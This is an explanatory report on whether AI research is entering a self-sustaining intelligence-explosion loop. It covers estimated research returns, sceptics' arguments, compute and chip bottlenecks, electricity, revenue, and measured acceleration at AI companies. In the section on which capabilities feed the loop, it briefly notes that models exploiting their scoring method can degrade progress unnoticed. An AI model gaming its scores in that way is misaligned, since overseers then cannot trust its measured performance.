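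The estimate of what happened covers the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 per cent a point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). An average of 15 per cent would have required a more than ninefold gain.

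Almost every number in this comparison is weak. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be only about 4 per cent per point. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Engineering is only part of research, so doubling what engineers get done less than doubles research effort.

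The 15 per cent figure is no firmer, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. The table below assumes research effort triples every year and varies only the growth of algorithmic efficiency, using the estimates the authors list.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
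| 2.5-fold (pretraining, leading models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, used by the authors) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

On the fastest estimate, 9 per cent would already be above the threshold. But research effort may be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew tenfold a year while algorithms still improved only threefold, the threshold would rise to about 32 per cent. The authors' conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is a reasonable best guess, but these data can't rule out that it does.

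The paper predicts that the effect of capability on research effort will rise. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which barely helped them. If the effect is rising, the 9 per cent figure understates the current effect, because it is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has data detailed enough to show how the gain was spread.

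### Which of the four components feed the loop

Improvements in general intelligence affect the widest range of capabilities. A method that lets a model learn any task from fewer examples makes it both a better AI researcher and a better lawyer, so it raises narrow and broad capability together. The standard example is the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Its inventors designed it to translate text, but it also worked well for writing programs and generating images.

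Skill at writing training code or running experiments is narrow capability, so it contributes directly to further AI improvement. Skill at nursing or law mostly doesn't. The important exception is revenue, because a company that sells a better legal assistant has more money for chips, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in a fuller version of their model, where broad capability also contributes to later improvements. They note that this obviously happens inside AI companies already, but expect loops through the whole economy to be slower than those through algorithms.

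Scientific discoveries also differ in how much they contribute to self-improvement. Discoveries about machine learning help AI improve itself once a company uses them, unlike discoveries about the ocean. Physics and materials science are in between, because a better way to make chips would help every later model, but only after someone had built the factories.

The equations leave out goals because goals are not a quantity that grows. Goals determine which loop the effort goes into. If a company moved half its research agents from algorithms to cancer research, progress in algorithms would slow even though no capability had fallen. Goals also determine what counts as a rise in capability. If models exploit the scoring method, the effect is like a fall in pass-through, except that the company may not notice it.

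Improving one capability can improve another by supplying something it was short of. Better programming let researchers run more experiments for the same effort, and those experiments may lead to a better learning method, which would improve all the other capabilities. But as with algorithms, the gain from improving one ability is limited by the work it doesn't speed up. If a team spends half its time writing code and half deciding what to try, perfect coding agents can at most double its output, and any further gain has to come from better decisions.

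### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop in which models can keep improving models, larger gains from each model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency as the loop continues. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but thinks friction will keep all three conditions from being met, so he calls the process "lossy" self-improvement.

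The first source of friction Lambert expects is combining many small improvements. An agent can lower one number, such as a model's loss, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He attributes more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of the later stages of training to gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse elsewhere. He remembers similar excitement between 2017 and 2022 about automated searches for network designs, but those searches never changed his own work.

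His second source of friction is the difficulty of using large numbers of agents well. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose the same solutions. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar case in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026).

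Undirected agents in the weak-to-strong project did converge on similar ideas. Lambert's arithmetic has held up less well, because it assumes that a person has to think of every task, and the thousands of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed little human direction. But that was a single problem with a definite answer, so it is stronger evidence about how many agents can be used productively than about whether they can judge a model by many measures at once.

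The third friction is competition within companies for money and chips, which people will continue to allocate. Lambert thinks this competition has only a small effect on the pace, but makes a company unlikely to give billions of dollars of computing power to agents working alone.

His forecast of roughly linear progress means different things on different scales. If *A* itself grew linearly, the total elasticity would be about zero, and the loop would add nothing. But on the Epoch index, algorithms that become three times as efficient every year add about seven points a year, which is also linear. Linear progress on benchmarks is therefore compatible with exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency, but not with a rising growth rate.

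He remained doubtful in his later essays, but his doubts shifted. In September, Lambert (2026) accepted in *Where I stand on RSI* that thousands of agents would soon be working fairly productively at the leading companies, and he attributed part of the alarm there to an anxious, competitive culture. In October, he predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that models would become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature, which is a growth spurt in the terms used above.

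### Naam and diminishing returns

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model but thinks the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on their figures. If the threshold is 15 per cent a point, Naam's range implies that each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent, so the 16 points since early 2025 would have raised research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. That is far below what Anthropic's engineers reported, but it is plausible if they overestimated their gains and if research depends as much on computing power as on people. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

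*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's four main arguments: AI can still automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability speeds up research less than the one before, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips, and there was no sign of acceleration. The last argument has held up least well, because Naam was writing in September, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic found an acceleration and attributed most of it to AI.

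The argument from rising costs is stronger, and other economists support it. Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last, so ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. A direct elasticity below one would produce rising costs, but acceleration requires only that the total elasticity be above one. Researchers still have to measure separately how much AI adds to research.

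One experiment suggests that AI may add less than we would expect from its early successes. METR had an agent speed up the training of a small language model, a task that is also the subject of a public contest. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding more at about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the lowest-hanging apples. If the pattern holds generally, running more agents, or running them more cheaply, will add little once the easy gains are gone. But the agent's results come from a single run, and a later model might find harder improvements rather than just find the easy ones faster.

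*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, though sceptical of a rapid explosion, suggests that returns may diminish only within the current paradigm and that a sufficiently capable AI might find a new one. It expects some of this in the coming decade, at first from researchers working closely with agents. Burtsev's model also allows for this. As a paradigm nears its limit, progress gets so much harder that any loop drops below the threshold, but a new architecture can move the limit. Past diminishing returns are therefore a good guide to the next few improvements but a poor guide to whether AI will find a new paradigm.

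### Patel's reply to the sceptics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel held views closer to Lambert's until the summer of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because a computer can check many of its results.

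In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that AI is uneven, since a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. But he points out that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects automated research to produce that much progress in a single year. On this view, broad capabilities may always trail narrow ones and still improve faster than they ever have. The transformer is evidence for this view, as are models that reason before answering, which began with school mathematics and simple programs and then proved useful elsewhere.

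Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in defining a measure that models can't exploit and in finding data for it. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. But Lambert points out that lower loss has never guaranteed a model that people find more useful. And GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can master unfamiliar games, at least small ones, and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

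His answer about data is better supported. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, much as Millidge had proposed. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers had filtered it better and generated more synthetic data, and neither job requires expertise in medicine or law. An AI that can do machine learning research could probably do both. The study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show how far this applies to the practice environments that companies now pay doctors and other experts to build.

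## How computing power, chips and electricity limit the loop

An AI that could do all of a machine learning researcher's thinking would still need a great deal of computing power to test its ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments in a broad sense, which covers tests at various sizes, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

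The $5 billion total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the rest of the year. The cost of the final runs is partly guesswork. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, which could cost from $130 million to $1.2 billion at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the highest figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

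In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

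MiniMax's higher share depends on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models, and falls to about 12 per cent without them. The shares also measure spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments, experiments account for less of the computation than of the cost. Later figures give only totals. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI in 2025 and press reports of $4.1 billion for Anthropic.

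### Substitutes and complements

Suppose that AI multiplies the thinking that goes into research while the number of chips stays the same. If thinking and experiments are substitutes, researchers can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, as a power company can burn gas when it is short of coal. If they are complements, like left and right shoes, more of one is of little use without more of the other. Economists cover both cases, and everything in between, with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights, it is

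*R* = (½*E*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *R* is research output, *E* is experimental compute, and *L* is research labour by people or AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above one if compute and labour are substitutes and below one if they are complements. When σ is one, the formula becomes the square root of the product of *E* and *L*.

With one unit of each input, output is also one. If σ is 0.5, then *r* is −1, and increasing only the labour a thousandfold raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2.

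| σ | Output with 2 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.41 | 17 | 88 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 | 250,000 |

When σ is below one, output has a ceiling, however much labour is added. Output can at most double when σ is 0.5, but it can grow 512-fold when σ is 0.9. Saying that computing power is a bottleneck could therefore mean that research will hardly speed up at all, or that it will speed up several hundredfold before levelling off.

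In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue that the effect of scarce computing power on the loop depends on σ, which measures how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. If σ is above one, scarce experiments don't prevent an explosion, and the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is below one, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

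The formula also overstates the contribution of AI labour, because agents run on chips too. If a company has a fixed stock of chips, running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments.

### Opposite answers from the same data

If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu used this relationship to try to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected data for 27 company-years and compared changes in training compute per employee with changes in wages relative to chip rental prices.

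Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that computing power and labour are strong substitutes. The second measured experimental compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

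The results differ because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of a computing operation halves in a year and the largest training runs use four times as many operations, an experiment at the largest size costs twice as much. If wages stay the same and the company spends more on computing power relative to wages, this counts as a switch to the cheaper input in the first calculation, and as paying more for something the company couldn't do without in the second.

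The data are too weak to show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research that year as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption weakens the second calculation most, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first calculation has better data, but if it were correct, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result.

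The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if they do, but that nobody knows whether they do. Some theoretical work does not address the question. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but explicitly excludes shortages of experimental compute.

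Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But their answers would probably reveal little about σ. In the table above, doubling labour raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. With a hundred times the labour, output would rise about 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if it is 2. Companies can't hire enough researchers to test an increase that large, but they could run a hundred times as many agents.

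### Improvements that appear only in large models

One reason to expect experiments to get larger is that some improvements hardly show in small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and others at MIT tried to account for an estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer components from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

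Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of data, which also matters more at large scale, multiplies the gain by 3.7. Including the smaller changes, they could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. For small training runs, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

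The largest model in these tests had 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated from far smaller models. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap, so the size of the result is less certain than its direction.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looks like progress in algorithms is really growth in computing power. They consider a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in how much computing power goes into training them. The models' efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A company that stopped adding chips would lose this part of its apparent progress, however many AI researchers it had. It might also overlook an advance as important as the transformer, because a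 method that works well only in large models can look mediocre in a small test.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding and illustrate an extreme version of it. In their example, capability equals training compute (*T*) multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithms (*A*). If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the company has more training compute.

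Their other explanation is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept buying more chips. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed supply, but an AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would. Academic laboratories already look for such methods to some extent.

This is a good reason not to treat the historical pattern as a law, but it doesn't show that anyone who looks for equally large gains will find them. Human entrants in the contest to train a small language model quickly kept finding improvements, but nobody has shown that such gains would add up to an advance as large as the transformer.

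### Getting more from each experiment

AI could also reduce the number of chips that research needs by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and wasting less chip time. These gains multiply. If experiments were a tenth of the size, each discovery took half as many of them, and the chips did twice as much useful work per hour, the same hardware would support 40 times as many discoveries.

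Waste is probably the easiest of these to reduce. Denain and Wu list failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs among the reasons chips do less useful work during experiments. Even for the main stages of final runs, they assume chips reach only 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed. Perfect use would therefore multiply the output of those runs by three to seven. This gain can happen only once, and growth in the world's supply of chips provides at least as much in a year or two.

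Choosing experiments better can also help only up to a limit. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect judgement would save nine tenths of the computing power. In practice the possible saving is smaller, because researchers learn from failures and cannot always predict which experiments will fail.

Shrinking experiments has no such obvious limit. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. A fixed factor of a thousand would not change whether research eventually stalls. But if AI kept reducing the size of run needed, to a ten-thousandth and beyond, the effect would be the same as a growing supply of chips.

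An experiment by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small models can help identify even methods that work only at large scale. The researchers compared models of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with size. But they already knew which design had won. An AI that had to pick the winner from thousands of unfamiliar candidates would follow many misleading trends, and it would still need some large runs to identify them.

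### From chip factories to local consent

If research does need more computing power, someone has to make the chips, house them and supply the electricity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. Hardware trends alone are therefore increasing the supply of AI labour faster than the supply of compute for experiments, which helps the loop much less if the two are complements.

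Chip factories have to expand their output of memory as well as processors. A model's weights have to be held in fast memory close to the processor. This memory now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A better model cannot increase the supply of chips through design alone, because new factories take years to build and rely on know-how that manufacturers have not written down.

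Demand for computing power has outgrown supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not meet demand. By May, the price of renting a chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips also take roughly three to six months to come into use after they are sold.

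The chips also need electricity. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI has converted the figures into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| End of year | Power capacity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Over these two years, OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold and its power capacity more than 9-fold, so more efficient chips less than doubled its computing power per gigawatt. The company expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip, so 12 gigawatts would cost about $460 billion, though OpenAI has mostly rented its data centres from companies that pay for the construction.

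The leading companies have grown faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share is 20 per cent and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

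To keep the supply of computing power growing fourfold a year, investment would have to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which is conceivable only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Longer training runs can't make up the difference. They have lengthened by about 40 per cent a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and the leading models will probably reach that limit around 2027.

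If investment stayed flat, companies would still add chips every year, and each new generation would be better than the last. Computing power would keep growing, but no longer at the rates that drove recent progress.

Local opposition can block a data centre even when a company has the money and the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and of $85 billion worth over three years. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $85 billion would pay for a little over two gigawatts, slightly more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. That sum is small compared with a year's worldwide investment, and some of the developers may have built elsewhere, so local opposition has probably delayed the expansion more than it has reduced it. It would matter more if it spread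 to most of the places with enough spare electricity.

### Physical headroom

Software can improve faster than anyone can build the hardware to run it. Burtsev measures this gap as "physical headroom", which is the computing power available when software first makes a given level of capability possible, divided by the computing power that level needs. A headroom of 2 means companies have twice the computing power they need, while a headroom below 1 means they know how to build the system but don't yet have enough computing power to run it.

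His example starts at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and ends at superintelligence, meaning much better performance on the same tasks. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year. In one scenario, software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. The delays in the table follow from these assumptions.

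| Headroom at AGI | Delay to AGI | Years after software reaches AGI until hardware can support superintelligence | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 10.1 | None |
| 2 | None | 15.6 | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 19.6 | 7.7 years |

Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, and capacity is now growing much faster than he assumes. At the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, capacity would grow the necessary fiftyfold in about four years, so a headroom of 2 would be enough.

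Faster software progress reverses this conclusion. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software progress leads from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. Even at 2.6-fold a year, capacity would grow by only about half in that time, so companies would need a headroom of about 65 to avoid a delay. Hardware therefore matters most when self-improvement is fastest, unless the improved algorithms also reduce the computing power that superintelligence needs.

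This calculation assumes, too generously, that a hardware shortage delays the use of better systems without weakening the research loop that produces them. As Burtsev acknowledges, computing power can also affect the loop itself, and a company that cannot run its best model cannot use it for research.

### When revenue pays for more chips

Better AI can also relax these limits by earning revenue that a company can spend on more computing power. Anthropic is the clearest example. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites the company's share prospectus, which reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing power. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Epoch AI puts the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure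 in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The revenue loop can add to the algorithm loop. In the earlier illustrative case, the direct elasticity of discovery was 0.5 and the route through AI added 0.4. Under Cunningham and colleagues' fuller condition, this gives the algorithm loop a strength of 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which is not enough to sustain acceleration. If 1 per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.3 per cent, the company accumulates chips in proportion to its revenue, and 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.8 per cent, then the revenue loop has a strength of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The two loops together have a strength of 1.04, just above the threshold of one needed to sustain acceleration.

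Customers use much of the new computing power, so it never reaches researchers. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion running models for customers and $4.1 billion on research and development. The company also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for chips, and they could prioritize their own needs, according to its prospectus. A company can use its revenue to buy a larger share of the world's chips quickly, but the total can grow only as fast as factories and power supplies expand.

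For that reason, the revenue loop is much slower than the algorithm loop. A company can use a better training method in its next model within months, but the money a model earns in 2026 may pay for chips that don't arrive until 2031. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $417 billion to deals for computing power that start in 2026 or 2027, and another $125 billion to $150 billion to capacity that becomes available between 2028 and 2031.

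Investors shorten the delay by paying before the revenue exists. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Finance is a tighter constraint for the companies that build the data centres. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference for as long as lenders expect AI revenue to keep growing. If lenders changed their minds, construction would slow even if models kept improving as fast as before.

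## What has been measured inside AI companies

Companies and outside evaluators have tried to estimate how much of the progress in AI research comes from AI itself, which a company's spending on chips doesn't show. They have counted code, surveyed staff, checked how often agents finish their tasks, and compared successive models on benchmarks and pretraining loss. Their estimates of AI's effect range from a gain of about 15 per cent to a twelvefold gain, largely because they measure different things.

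### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR has worked out what an eightfold increase in code might imply about research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that they divide their time sensibly. His answer hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work such as thinking and interpreting results.

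| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds it up. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which leaves them far more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The close agreement is partly luck, because these effects cancel when code output rises about seven- or eightfold.

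The eightfold rise is also hard to reconcile with the simplest kind of bottleneck, in which every result needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because it would free only half of the researchers' time.

All of this assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. With that lower figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with important code gives a research gain of only about 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also use AI to write code that is barely useful. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. His central estimate is that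 coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

Research speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments still need computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that if researchers become *x* times as productive, research goes about *x*^0.55 times as fast. By this rule, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires making them about 3.5 times as productive.

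Redwood's own estimate is lower. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up at 1.6 for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 for AI progress overall. The overall figure is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, and labour is only one input to better algorithms. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and data. Kwa reasons similarly, so much of the gap comes from the starting number, which nobody has measured directly.

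### How much faster people feel

In a May 2026 survey, METR asked technical workers about speed and value separately. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would once have skipped as not worth the time. The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring may therefore overstate the gain in useful research.

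People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but said in February 2026 that the new data were unreliable. More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which METR thinks probably biased the measured speed-up downwards. METR also couldn't accurately measure the time developers spent on tasks when they ran several agents at once.

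Surveys are easy to run, but METR doesn't put much weight on them. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. By October, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. That average comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

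### How often agents finish the work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that this had risen to $2,400, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000. These figures measure how much the agents were used, so a night spent on a useless idea raises them as much as a night that leads to a discovery.

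Task success is a more informative measure. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the software that runs models for users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, an agent would complete both without help about 20 per cent of the time.

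The rise from 23 to 46 per cent is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that the agents fail at. In the September data, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, counting only those whose outcome it could determine. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed at least one human intervention.

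At OpenAI, more agent work has not led to a matching rise in experiments. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the company's agent use had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor had risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of chips could explain this, and fewer but better experiments might still speed up progress.

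### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Code, surveys and task success measure the work that goes into a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed whether the models themselves were improving faster. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

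METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

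When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the finding. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would not weaken the finding.

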